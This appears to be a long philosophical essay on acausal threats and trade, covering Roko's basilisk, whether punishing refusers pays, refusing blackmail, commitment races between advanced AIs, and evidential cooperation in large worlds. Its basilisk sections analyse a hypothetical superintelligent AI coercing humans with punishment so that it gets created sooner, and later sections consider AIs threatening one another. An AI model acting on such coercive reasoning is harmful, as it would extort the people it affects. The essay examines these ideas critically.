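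The defender in Demski's debate also argues that an agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would choose to remain one. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. But an agent that always keeps its decision theory could still have started with a bad prior.

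The symmetry objection therefore undermines the unconditional claim that a UDT agent pays Omega, but it doesn't refute UDT. The agent pays if, under its prior, the expected reward for paying is greater than the expected reward for refusing. In the case of Omega and the original No-mega, No-mega takes longer to describe, which is a fairly good reason to pay. If the prizes have no limit and the beings can follow any rule, someone who can't say which choice her prior favors doesn't know what UDT recommends.

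## Do real agents have reasons to punish or reward some acts rather than others?

No-mega and the lizards have no motive for rewarding or punishing anyone. Their inventors gave them rules of reward and punishment to make a point about decision theory, and beings with the opposite rules are just as easy to invent. A being produced by evolution or engineering would have goals, and would presumably threaten people only if that served its goals. The target of an acausal threat can then ask what such beings would want her to do, and whether they would gain anything by carrying out the threat.

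### Roko's basilisk

A LessWrong user called Roko described the best-known acausal threat in a July 2010 post. Roko supposed that people might one day build a superintelligent AI that pursued humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a goal that follows human wishes while leaving room for moral progress. Such an AI would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as soon as possible. (One forum user estimated that each day's delay would lose about 150,000 lives.) Roko argued that it might therefore punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more.

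LessWrong's page on the subject explains the logic with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob will not exist until after Alice has acted, but she knows his source code and can work out from it that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob follows CDT, he would see no point in spending resources to reward or punish a choice she has already made, and Alice could tell this from his code. But Bob may instead follow UDT or timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. He may then see his choice as linked to Alice's prediction of it, and punish her because a policy of punishing makes her more likely to pay.

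Roko did not want people to obey this AI, and he concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI with such goals. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years, and many outsiders inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, the users generally didn't. The argument is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because the AI would supposedly single out people who had heard the argument.

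The argument resembles Pascal's wager, and *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a paper in the study of religion, considers its debt to older religious arguments. A natural reply is to point to possible rival AIs, as Diderot answered Pascal with a rival god. An April 2026 forum post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, tries to resist this reply by dropping the assumption that the AI is benevolent, since an AI with almost any goal can achieve more if it exists. Readers voted the post down, but it discusses the symmetry objection in some detail.

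### Rivals that punish helpers

The post credits a user called Interstice with the argument that many AIs might compete to influence the people whose work could lead to any of them. If AI A punishes people who did not help create it, then AI B, which loses its chance to exist if A is created, has a reason to punish people who did.

B has a sensible motive, unlike A's dual, which would want to exist and yet punish people for helping it to exist. The rival-punisher argument therefore doesn't need a being that acts against its own interests. But it lacks the dual-agent argument's main advantage, because nothing about B suggests that it is as probable as A or that its punishments are as severe.

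Rivals can still remove a person's reason to help any of the AIs. Suppose that exactly one of ten equally probable AIs will exist, that a person can help only one of them, and that whichever exists will inflict a loss of 90 units on anyone who didn't help it. If she helps nobody, she loses 90 units. Helping one AI reduces her expected loss to 0.9 × 90 = 81, so she should help one. Now suppose that each AI also inflicts an extra loss of m units on people who helped a rival. Her expected loss from helping one AI is then 0.9 × (90 + m), which is more than 90 if m is greater than 10, so a fairly small extra penalty makes it better to help none of them. But if she has good reason to give one AI a probability of 0.9, her expected loss from helping it is only 0.1 × (90 + m), and m would have to exceed 810 to make helping it a mistake.

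*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* replies that the AIs could coordinate. Theories like UDT are supposed to help agents cooperate, so it would be surprising if agents that followed them kept making threats that worked against each other. Even if that's true, we don't know what they would agree on. They might agree to punish everyone who failed to help AI in general, or to make no threats at all. Making no threats would save all of them resources, and would be closer to the norms that the researcher Andrew Critch expects among large numbers of distant agents.

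In the forum exchange that led to the post, its author suggested treating all future AIs as one group with a shared interest in being created. A critic answered that making one AI more likely makes another less likely. The author replied that an AI would regard a slightly altered version of itself as much the same being. The critic said that if a person can make only slight alterations, the AI has no reason to threaten her. The author thought that the AI might care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling a universe. The critic replied that whichever AI lost by the change would care too.

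The critic is right that the total gain equals the total loss. If exactly one AI will exist, and a person's help raises A's chance of being that AI from 30% to 31%, its rivals together lose one percentage point. But if there are a hundred equally probable rivals, each loses only a hundredth of a point, so each has only a hundredth as much motive to punish her for helping A as A has to punish her for not helping. Since punishing uses resources, it could be worthwhile for A but not for any of its rivals.

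The totals also change if there may be no such AI. Suppose her help raises the chance that someone creates a superintelligent AI from 80% to 81%. This may make every possible AI more likely and reduce only the chance that no AI exists to punish anyone. Rival AIs therefore offer the least protection against a demand they all share, such as a demand to hurry.

The possible AIs probably would not all have a reason to favor haste, because hurrying may affect which AI people build. The critic suggested that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group among the possible ones. Attempts to give an AI such values may partly succeed, while failed attempts would produce AIs with many different values. An AI with roughly human values might well exist only because people worked carefully, and it would then have a reason to oppose haste.

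### Possible AIs are not a random sample

Another participant in the exchange argued that if there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible beings on each side of an acausal bargain, the expected gain from any one bargain is too close to zero to be worth considering. The post's author replied, fairly, that this calculation treats all the beings as equally likely. If one kind of being has a probability of one in a thousand, imagining more kinds doesn't lower that probability.

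People who discuss the many-gods objection in connection with AI have also pointed out that future AIs won't be a random sample of all possible minds. Developers build AIs to do useful work, and most possible minds couldn't do any. Even an AI that went on to fill the universe with paperclips would probably have been built by people who wanted paperclips. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that the basilisk would come from the same planet as its targets, perhaps within a few decades of their thinking about it, whereas Pascal's mugger claims powers from outside the universe. We can therefore learn something about which AIs are likely to exist by looking at how developers work and what they want, but we have no comparable evidence about a god's preferences, such as which numbers it likes to contemplate.

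The post's author also argued in the exchange that exact opposites are rare. If one AI wants to cover the universe with spherical planets of water, another is unlikely to want the reverse, because the reversed goal would be much more complicated. The claim about complexity seems wrong, since a short instruction can reverse a goal just as it can swap a being's two responses. A better reason is that hardly anybody would want to build an AI to minimise the number of water planets. But an AI that merely wants the same matter for something else also has a motive to punish the water-planet AI's helpers.

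The author compared a future AI to Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Nobody can predict its exact moves, but anybody who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. Similarly, we might predict that an AI would want to exist and to hold resources without understanding much else about it. The critic answered that people have a good theory of chess and long experience of it, but no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would approach acausal bargaining. Both seem to have a point. The comparison supports a guess about what an AI would want, but not about whether it would use punishment to get it, which depends on whether punishment works.

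An older post, *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, discusses whether merely thinking about the basilisk is evidence about what kind of world one is in. It describes a person deciding whether to help create simulated people who will face the same question and suffer if they answer no. Perhaps one person in ten thousand ever considers this question if the world is as it appears, but nearly everyone does if people who answered yes have filled the universe with such simulations. Considering the question is then 10,000 times as likely in the second world, so it looks like strong evidence that one is in that world.

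The poster concedes that any hypothesis on which most observers have this thought gets the same support. One such hypothesis is that the simulators punish people who answer *yes*. The evidence makes both hypotheses 10,000 times as likely relative to the ordinary world, but leaves the ratio between them unchanged. In the comments, the poster also came to doubt the assumption that a person should reason as if she were randomly drawn from all observers.

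### Does it pay to carry out a threat?

Yudkowsky's main reply to Roko, in his 2014 statement, was that a future AI would have no incentive to punish anybody, because punishment uses resources and cannot change what people have already done. This argument doesn't depend on weighing one AI against another. It would settle the matter for a CDT agent, but Yudkowsky rejects CDT, and he acknowledged that most theories on which agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on the argument. An agent that follows such a theory may ask whether a *policy* of punishing would serve its goals.

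Suppose that the AI loses 1 unit by punishing a person and gains 100 units if she helps, and that a policy of punishing refusers has a 0.001 probability of making her help when she would otherwise have refused. The AI then gains 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 units on average from her help. But she still refuses with probability 0.999, and the AI must then punish her, so it loses 0.999 units on average from punishing. The AI's expected net loss from the policy is about 0.9 units.

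In general, let V be the value of her help, c what the punisher loses by punishing her, and r the probability that the policy changes her behaviour. If she would never help without the threat, the policy is worthwhile when rV is greater than (1 − r)c, or equivalently when r exceeds c/(V + c). With the figures above, r must exceed 1/101, or just under 1%. If her help were worth a million units, r would only need to exceed about one in a million.

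A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why an AI couldn't decide to punish people because doing so made them slightly more likely to cooperate. It could, if the resources needed for punishment were the only obstacle. A superintelligent AI might need very few resources to punish one person, and might put an enormous value on coming into existence. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the AI could use even fewer by punishing refusers in only a small, random fraction of possible worlds. But punishing in one world in a hundred also reduces the expected punishment to a hundredth, which limits the benefit to the AI.

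A more serious obstacle, which Yudkowsky pointed out, is that a blackmailer would rather bluff. He compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in which a player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. The target could rule out a bluff only with very detailed knowledge of the AI. In 2014 Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

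So r has to measure how much the target's behaviour depends on whether the AI would *really* punish her. The table shows the AI's expected gain, with the same cost of 1 and value of 100:

| | AI would punish refusers | AI would not |
|---|---|---|
| Target can't tell which, and complies 5% of the time either way | 5 − 0.95 = 4.05 | 5 |
| Target can tell, and complies 90% of the time if the AI would punish, otherwise never | 90 − 0.1 = 89.9 | 0 |

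In the first row, fear makes some people help, but the AI still does better if it punishes nobody. Raising the value of their help to a million units doesn't change this, because the AI then gets 50,000 units on average whether or not it punishes the others. The reader's suggestion therefore fails if the rise in cooperation comes from fear alone.

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* disputes the claim that people know too little, arguing that most of a superintelligent mind is irrelevant to the decision to punish and that a human can follow the short piece of reasoning that is relevant. But an AI might go through this reasoning and then notice something that defeats it, such as that its targets couldn't tell a real threat from a bluff. A person who has followed the short argument therefore doesn't know whether it is complete. The post answers that if an AI could logically discard the argument,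 the argument was unsound all along. That is true, but it isn't a reason to think the argument is sound. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* guesses that a person would need a brain at least the size of a planet to simulate an AI well enough to make a specific deal with it.

If the stakes are large enough, even a very faint link between the person's choice and the AI's real behaviour could matter. If her help is worth 10²⁴ times what the AI gives up by punishing her, r need only exceed about one in 10²⁴. According to one forum user, somebody asked Soares whether a superintelligence could really make the probability that it was worth punishing a person that low, and he said flatly that it could. He may be right, but the argument about bluffing shows only that r is zero for a target who can't tell the difference at all, and very small for one who knows almost nothing.

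### Refusing threats and accepting promises

The target can also make r small by her own policy. LessWrong's page suggests that the best general response to blackmail is a credible commitment never to give in, even when giving in would do less harm. A participant in the discussion of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* thought the same applies to acausal blackmail, since neither kind is worth attempting against someone who reliably refuses.

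Refusing a promise has a different result. Suppose that complying costs the target 10 units, that a threatener would inflict a loss of 50 on her for refusing, and that a promiser would give her 30 for complying. Suppose too that both predict her policy correctly and act only if they stand to gain. Her results are then:

| Her policy | With a possible threatener | With a possible promiser |
|---|---|---|
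| Comply | −10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| Refuse | 0, since a threat would be useless | 0, since she doesn't earn the reward |

She does best to refuse the threat and accept the promise. Yudkowsky had described the same policy in his 2010 reply to Roko: "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail".

The formula for dual agents leaves out this difference. It gives each being a fixed probability and multiplies it by the stake, so a punishment of 50 for refusing counts as much as a reward of 50 for complying. But if beings make threats only when threats work, the probability of meeting a punisher depends on the target's policy. This applies to threats in both directions, since AI B gains nothing by punishing A's helpers if punishment never changes what people do. A person who reliably refuses therefore doesn't need to know whether A or B is more probable, and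 for threats of this kind she can set aside both the cancellation and the unmanageability versions of the objection. She still has to estimate which promise is worth more if one being would reward her for building libraries and another for leaving the land empty.

A forum user suggested that an AI with great resources would not need threats, because it could reward the people who created it, and they would prefer to deal with an AI that rewarded them. Another user thought that a mixture of rewards and punishments might work best. But if people respond to offers of reward and refuse only threats, adding punishments has no effect.

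However, it can be hard to tell a threat from a promise. Suppose a being gives 30 units to people who build libraries and nothing to anyone else. If it would have given nothing to anybody had it been unable to influence them, it is making a promise. If it would have given everyone 30 units, it is threatening to withhold them. The payoffs are identical in both cases, and in the acausal case the target can't observe what the being would have done and can only infer it from the being's likely goals. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has yet formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail, and UDT itself is not fully formalised.

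Decision theorists also disagree about whether such refusals are rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* gives blackmail as a standard example of a situation where it would be better to be irrational. As with one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT can agree that it is better to be known as someone who refuses, and still hold that refusing is a mistake once a credible threat has arrived.

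An agent can refuse to give in to a threat without retaliating. In the discussion of *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one participant described Rolf Nelson's idea that people could commit to creating thousands of AIs that would punish any AI that tormented simulated people. The original poster objected that this would mean creating intelligent beings in order to punish them, much like the blackmailer does. Yudkowsky opposes what he calls utility-function inverters, which threaten to bring about whatever their targets most dislike. He wants people to destroy such agents, but not by threatening them in the same way.

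### Can a person keep to such a policy?

Several people in these discussions doubted that humans can bind themselves to refuse. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* admits that a bad enough punishment might make its author give in. But a refusal policy need not be perfect. Suppose the threatener loses 1 unit by punishing and gains 100 if the target complies. The threat then has to change the target's behaviour about 1% of the time to be worth making, so a person who would give in one time in 500 is firm enough. If her help were worth a million units, she would have to be firmer than anybody could reasonably claim to be, and her safety would depend mostly on how hard it is to tell a real threat from a bluff.

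She might also suffer because other people are less firm. Suppose an AI can't distinguish between individuals and must choose one policy for a thousand people, of whom 20 would give in to a real threat. It gains 20 × 100 = 2,000 units from those 20 and uses 980 to punish the rest, so it gains overall even though 98% of people refuse. For this reason, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma among the people threatened, in which each fears being the one who refuses while others comply. But the 20 must be able to tell a real threat from a bluff. If they would have given in to a bluff as well, the AI saves 980 units by punishing nobody.

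Some beings might punish people who refuse their threats even when they expect to gain nothing by it, as human terrorists sometimes do out of ideology. In the earlier example, the target loses 50 units if she refuses such a being and 10 if she complies. If a fraction f of possible threateners would punish refusal anyway, her expected loss is 50f from refusing and 10 from complying, so refusing is better as long as f is below one fifth. The true threshold is probably higher, since complying gives other beings a reason to threaten her too. Whether she should refuse therefore still depends on an estimate, but only of how common such beings are. If their punishments serve no goal, it is also more plausible that a being that punishes one act is matched by another that punishes the opposite act.

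### Threats between advanced AIs

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed with Yudkowsky that acausal threats by AIs against humans probably don't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not it shares human values. Two advanced AIs might know each other well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. This is the case in the second row of the table of the AI's gains, where a real threat is worth 89.9 units and a bluff is worth nothing. The commenter thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help. Partly for this reason, the commenter wanted AIs whose philosophical competence keeps up with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' mistakes.

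Such AIs might also get into a *commitment race*, in which each tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Yudkowsky thinks this happens only if at least one of them responds foolishly to an agent that seems committed. In his example, two people get $10 to share if they agree on a split, and nothing if they don't. One insists on $6. The other, who considers $5 fair, agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. If she agrees 82% of the time, the first person can expect 0.82 × $6 = $4.92, which is less than the $5 he would get by asking for an even split. She can expect only 0.82 × $4 = $3.28, which is less than the $4 she would get by giving in, but people who know her policy have no reason to demand $6.

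This works well if both sides have the same idea of what is fair. In a forum discussion of bargaining between AIs, one participant objected that nobody has shown that all AIs would adopt the same decision procedure and so make compatible demands. If the first person sincerely believes that $6 is his fair share, he may keep asking for it. Both will then get nothing 18% of the time, even though neither is trying to extort the other.

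## Can trade with many distant agents at once avoid the problem?

A person who refuses all threats still has to choose between competing promises. Several writers answer that she should treat distant beings as a population rather than deal with them one at a time. She should estimate how much support each aim has across that population, then do what it would most want from her as a whole. Opposite demands then weaken each other, but one side may still have more support.

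### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

The most developed version of this answer is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), the proposal that we promote the values of distant agents who reason as we do, because doing so is evidence that they promote ours. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduces it with a game that Douglas Hofstadter tried on his friends and colleagues. In Oesterheld's version, twenty people each receive a letter and must answer C or D without talking to each other. Answering C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, and answering D adds $5 to the player's own. The game is a prisoners' dilemma with many players. If everyone answers D, each gets $5, and if everyone answers C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. As in Lewis's version, a player who reasons evidentially and knows that the others think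 as she does should answer C.

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning seldom matters between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. It could matter a great deal if the universe contains vast numbers of civilisations that can never interact, because some of their inhabitants probably think about these puzzles as we do. Suppose someone cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where she lives. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art and science. A distant art lover, whose world is full of both art and suffering, may face the reverse choice. If the two reason alike, one's choice to help the other is evidence that the other will help in return.

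Oesterheld also works out when generosity is the better choice. Suppose n agents make perfectly correlated choices. Each can produce either b units of value by her own standards or g units for each of k partners picked at random. If all n are generous, each agent has a k/n chance of benefiting from any one agent's generosity, so she can expect n × (k/n) × g = kg units. Generosity is therefore better if kg is greater than b. For example, if each agent has one recipient, producing 11 units for a stranger is better than producing 10 for oneself. The result doesn't depend on n, and the calculation leaves out agents who would be selfish whatever these n agents did.

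If the correlation is weaker, the gift has to be worth more. Suppose two agents are each 80% likely to match the other's choice. One agent's cooperation then raises the probability of the other's from 0.2 to 0.8, and a gift must be worth more than 1/0.6, or 5/3, of what the giver gives up. (The 0.6 is the factor 2q − 1 from the calculation for a single threat.)

The correlation with any one distant agent may be far weaker than this, but Oesterheld denies that this makes ECL a Pascal's mugging. If each of a million balls in a box independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, someone who hasn't looked inside can be practically certain that the box contains hundreds of blue balls. Similarly, weak links with a vast number of agents make a large total effect likely, provided the links are mostly independent. But if there is a small chance that her choice is linked to everyone's and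 a large chance that it is linked to no one's, she is again betting on something improbable.

### Who counts as a partner

ECL shortens the list of beings to consider, because a partner has to reason about cooperation in a similar way. No-mega, which merely predicts people and rewards refusers, doesn't qualify. Oesterheld adds further conditions. A partner must care about the state of the world, including the distant regions where other partners live. Other partners must be able to learn what it values and act to promote it. And cooperation must leave everyone better off, which isn't always possible. Suppose a queen in one universe wants only paperclips, a king in another wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton less for their own.

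A partner need not be able to repay the help it receives. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who don't know their own positions on it. Each person can take $2 for herself or give $5 to the next person, who can never repay her. But if she gives, the person before her has probably given too, so she can expect $5 instead of $2. She can safely exclude agents who never cooperate on the basis of this kind of reasoning. But excluding people on narrower grounds, such as having values she finds silly, is evidence that others will exclude her.

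An objector can still look for duals among the partners. The dual of a similar reasoner would reason as she does and then do the opposite, so her generosity would be evidence of its selfishness. Oesterheld expects such agents to be rare, because evolution would seldom favor minds that invert their own conclusions. He also shows that the agents in a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with one another. In yes-or-no choices, if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C do the same. The covariance of two agents' choices, which measures how much they vary together, lies between −0.25 and 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of n agents, it can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)). With 1,001 agents, the average can be as high as 0.25 but no lower than −0.00025.

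This limit doesn't rule out cancellation. Suppose 500 agents always choose alike and 500 others always choose the opposite. Each agent then matches 499 others and differs from 500, so her covariances with them add up to −0.25. That is negligible compared with the nearly 250 she would have if all 1,000 chose alike. Oesterheld therefore still needs the premise that contrary agents are rare, and the point about evolution is a fairly good reason to accept it.

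### How the partners choose a compromise

The partners also have to decide how much weight each set of values gets. Oesterheld appeals to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Under this theorem, if the compromise ranks one prospect at least as high as another whenever every partner does, it must amount to maximising a weighted sum of the partners' utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so an agent could even give all the weight to herself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights. If two partners each favour themselves slightly, each will sometimes take 100 units for herself when she could have given the other 101, and over many such choices both end up worse off.

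Impartiality is hard to define, because utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying someone's utilities by 100 changes none of her choices but gives her 100 times the influence on the sum of everyone's utilities. Setting everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 would fix a scale, but it might leave some partners worse off than with no compromise. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire who gives a beggar's preferences equal weight devotes half her resources to them and gets little in return. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every partner the same expected gain, though he leaves open how to measure it.

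Treutlein models ECL as a bargaining problem and suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. For example, gains of 5 and 5 rank above gains of 8 and 1, because their product is 25 rather than 8. Agents who can't communicate need a solution that each can expect the others to choose, and Treutlein thinks this one may stand out enough for that.

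It is unclear what "without a deal" means when nobody actually bargains. The simplest assumption is that each agent would pursue its own values. But if agents can choose whatever fallback most improves their bargaining position, the fallback works like a threat, and Treutlein shows that the outcome can be worse than if they had all pursued their own values. An agent that refuses threats has reason to insist on the simpler assumption. Treutlein also finds that a compromise can be unstable, because some partners would do better by leaving and forming a separate compromise among themselves.

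### Opposed values with unequal support

Suppose that half of the partners, by weight, value scientific knowledge (W) and 30% value untouched wilderness (V). The other 20% value the absence of wilderness, because they think wild animals suffer too much. A partner with no special skills can add one unit of W, add one unit of V or remove one unit of V, all at the same cost:

| Act | Supporters of W | Supporters of V | Opponents of V | Total |
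|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add W | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Add V | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Remove V | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The opponents of wilderness cancel two thirds of its support, leaving V with a net weight of 0.1 against 0.5 for W. She should add W unless the same resources would add more than five units of V for each unit of W. Moderate errors in the weights don't change this. If some of the agents counted as supporting W supported V instead, W would stay ahead until the error reached 20 percentage points. With the dual agents, a difference of one in a trillion could change what she should do.

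The recommendation is this robust because nobody's stake is enormous. Suppose the opponents of wilderness cared a thousand times as much as everyone else, and the compromise counted this in full. Their 0.2 would become 200, and removing wilderness would outrank everything. Putting all the partners on a common scale prevents this, but it does so by limiting how much any partner can have at stake, much as bounded utility does.

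The example also assumes that nobody opposes W. If 26% of the partners wanted scientific knowledge and 24% wanted its absence, W would have a net weight of only 0.02, and V would come first. Among all imaginable beings, every supporter of W has an opponent. The argument for W therefore depends on considering only agents who probably exist, and on having reason to think that few of them dislike knowledge.

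Spending everything on W would be unfair to the supporters of wilderness, who would do better without a deal. Suppose the partners have 100 units of resources between them, and one unit creates or removes one unit of anything. Without a deal, they create 50 units of W, create 30 of V and remove 20 of V, so V increases by 10. The two sides can gain from a deal because their efforts on V partly cancel. If they agreed to create just those 10 units, they would have 40 left over for something they both value, such as curing diseases. Oesterheld recommends this kind of deal, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control cancel some of their funds against each other and give that money to a cause they agree on.

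### When the gains from trade shrink

Treutlein's model allows for uncertainty about what other agents value. When there are very many universes, what an agent does for herself in her own universe hardly affects her total, so nearly all of it depends on what the others do. Let p be the probability that a given distant agent has different values, and 1 − p the probability that it shares hers. Suppose a compromise gets her G units from each agent with different values, and loses her L units from each agent who shares hers, because that agent now compromises too. She gains if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. With G = 40 and L = 10, p must exceed 0.2. If she is certain that everyone shares her values, p is 0 and she gains nothing by compromising.

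Gains can shrink faster than p does. When a trade network loses members, fewer agents contribute, and those who remain contribute less because they have less to gain. Stuart Armstrong calls this the *double decrease* in his series of posts that began with *Acausal trade*.

A simple version of Treutlein's model shows how strong the effect can be. There are two sets of values, and each agent divides one unit of resources between them, with returns that grow as the square root of the amount. If every agent gives a share s to the values it doesn't hold, each can expect (1 − p)√(1 − s) + p√s from a typical distant agent. The best share is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), with these results:

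| Probability that a distant agent has the other values | Share each agent gives to the other values | Gain over no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.14% |

At the bottom of the table, halving the probability cuts the gain by more than three quarters. If returns are logarithmic, the gain falls more slowly and the best share is p.

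The double decrease lets an agent neglect imaginable beings with very improbable values, without finding equally improbable opponents to cancel them. With square-root returns, for example, a set of values with a probability of one in a million gets about a trillionth of her resources. But if distant agents' values are so varied that every set is rare, the same effect removes most of the reason to trade with any of them. Treutlein adds that trade becomes less attractive when agents disagree about how common each set of values is.

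### Norms for a society of agents

In 2023 Andrew Critch argued that people who worry about acausal trade concentrate too much on deals with a single partner. In the usual story, one civilisation simulates another, which simulates the first, and so on without end. Critch thinks that distant agents would more efficiently write out arguments or proofs about each other, which can avoid the regress. His preferred tool is a result in logic called Payor's Lemma. Let x be the statement "we all cooperate", and suppose the agents cooperate whenever there is a proof of the conditional "if x is provable, then x is true". The reasoning then goes as follows:

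1. If x is true, the conditional is true as well, so any proof of x can be extended to a proof of the conditional.
2. A proof of the conditional makes the agents cooperate, which makes x true.
3. Therefore, if x is provable, x is true. This is the conditional itself, and the agents now have a proof of it.
4. The agents therefore cooperate.

No agent has to simulate another. One reader doubted that proofs are the right model, because searching for them is impractical and nobody knows how to extend the method far beyond simple games.

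Critch's next step is closer to ECL. A civilisation can earn many rewards at once by making what the whole "acausal economy" values, rather than something for one partner. It can also help decide which norms this wider society adopts, and refuse trades that break them. Critch calls the resulting pattern of shared norms "acausal normalcy". He expects the norms to include respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or visiting another civilisation's planet. Cells, bodies, families and states all have boundaries, so very different agents could notice the same norm and expect others to notice it too.

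If Critch is right, the demands of distant agents are not evenly balanced. An agent that wants to keep existing has a reason to support a norm of consent, and hardly any reason to support a norm of invading each other at will. But this argument works best for general norms. A norm of consent does very little to settle whether a landowner should build a library on their land.

Readers also doubted that the norms would be so familiar. One suggested that most civilisations might, for reasons unknown to us, hate logarithmic spirals. Another argued that the norms of powerful agents should count for more, because an agent that knew it was the most powerful anywhere would gain little from cooperating, while a powerless one would be glad to avoid being crushed. Uncertainty about their rank may restrain powerful agents, but this reader saw no reason why it should exactly offset their advantage.

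Accounting for agents' power can reverse a recommendation. Suppose the weights in the wilderness example reflected only the number of agents, and each opponent of wilderness has twice the resources of each non-opponent. Including resources would raise the opponents' weight from 0.2 to 0.4 and lower the net weight of V from 0.1 to −0.1. W would still come first, but a partner who could affect only wilderness should now remove it.

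Oesterheld partly answers the problem of power. If agents choose a policy before learning how powerful they are, the strong have a reason to be kind to the weak. But an agent that already knows it is the strongest, and takes this into account, has no such reason.

### Agents who do not exist

Some people have proposed extending this veil of ignorance, saying that agents should keep to an ideal agreement among all *possible* agents, weighted by a prior that ignores which of them exist. This would bring back every imaginable punisher and rewarder, along with others that do the opposite.

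Later in *Acausal trade*, Armstrong argues that an existing agent has nothing to gain from such an agreement. Omega might tell a person that there was a 50% chance that someone with radically different values would have been born in her place. She might have agreed beforehand to give some weight to those values in return for similar treatment. But she could not have agreed to anything before she existed, and now that she exists she has already won the bet. Armstrong writes, "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." He contrasts this with counterfactual mugging, where an agent that thinks about the problem before the coin toss gains by becoming one that pays.

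Armstrong allows some exceptions. The agreement may be worth keeping if she might be a simulation run before the real person's birth, or if a large network of existing agents enforces it. If every possible world is real and she cares about what happens in the others, the unborn agents exist after all, and dealing with them is ordinary acausal trade.

His argument should persuade agents that judge a deal by what they can still gain from it. It is less persuasive for a UDT agent, which pays Omega on tails although it has nothing left to gain. If its prior includes worlds in which it was never born, and it cares about them, it may want to honour the agreement for the same reason. The argument also excludes only beings that are known not to exist. The library lover and its dual might exist, so each keeps whatever weight its probability gives it.

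### Simulations as a survey of values

An advanced civilisation might try to find out what others value by simulating them. Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, argues that such a civilisation would want to simulate our world because it seems to be approaching the point where it could make binding deals. Even a simulation run for entertainment would contain information about who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Whoever ran it could sell that information to neighbours who do want to trade.

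One reader replied that we can't be very sure acausal trade happens at all, because nobody has a decision theory without serious flaws from which to derive it. Davidson's title states the conclusion without a hedge, and the reader was right to add one. Someone else pointed out that producing information useful to traders is not the same as selling it to them.

The first reader also described a free-rider problem. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each can only simulate a sample and base its generosity on the average. If there are a trillion civilisations, one that stops contributing lowers the average by about a trillionth, saves its resources and still benefits from the others. If enough of them reason like this, trade collapses.

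The reply was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Each civilisation could then reward only those it has simulated and found to be generous to the civilisations they simulate in turn. A free-rider would lose about a million rewards instead of a trillionth of the average. This arrangement could be stable once established, but the person who suggested it wasn't sure that civilisations could reach that point.

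ECL also has a reply to free-riding that doesn't require monitoring. An agent that decides to free-ride has evidence that similar agents will do the same, so it can expect to lose more from their free-riding than it gains from its own. This deters only agents whose choices are correlated with those of many others and who treat that correlation as a reason to act. A CDT agent that isn't worried about being in a simulation would take the benefits and contribute nothing.

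A civilisation could answer the question about wilderness well by sampling. In a random sample of 1,000 partners of equal weight, the estimate of V's net support would usually fall between about 0.06 and 0.14, so the civilisation could tell that the net support was positive. But the sample must be representative. The civilisation needs to know roughly how common each kind of partner is to decide which ones to simulate and how often, and this is part of what it was trying to find out.

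### Can anyone know what distant agents value?

People today can't run such a survey, but Oesterheld thinks they can get weak evidence from biological and cultural evolution. For example, beings that evolved in groups may well have come to care about fairness and the welfare of others because these concerns helped their ancestors cooperate. Only the values that agents apply to distant events are relevant. How they want their own friends to behave doesn't matter, since nobody in another universe can affect it.

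A small mistake about what someone values could make an attempt to help them worthless. Yudkowsky gives the example of a mind that shares nearly all human values except the dislike of boredom, and so repeats one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld answers that ECL doesn't require anyone to satisfy one particular set of values. If the values of distant agents lie close together, an attempt that gets them slightly wrong still helps partners with slightly different values from the intended ones, but it helps nobody if the values form small, widely separated clusters. He doesn't claim to know which is true, though he suspects that in a large enough universe, agents somewhere hold many of the values that lie between those of human cultures.

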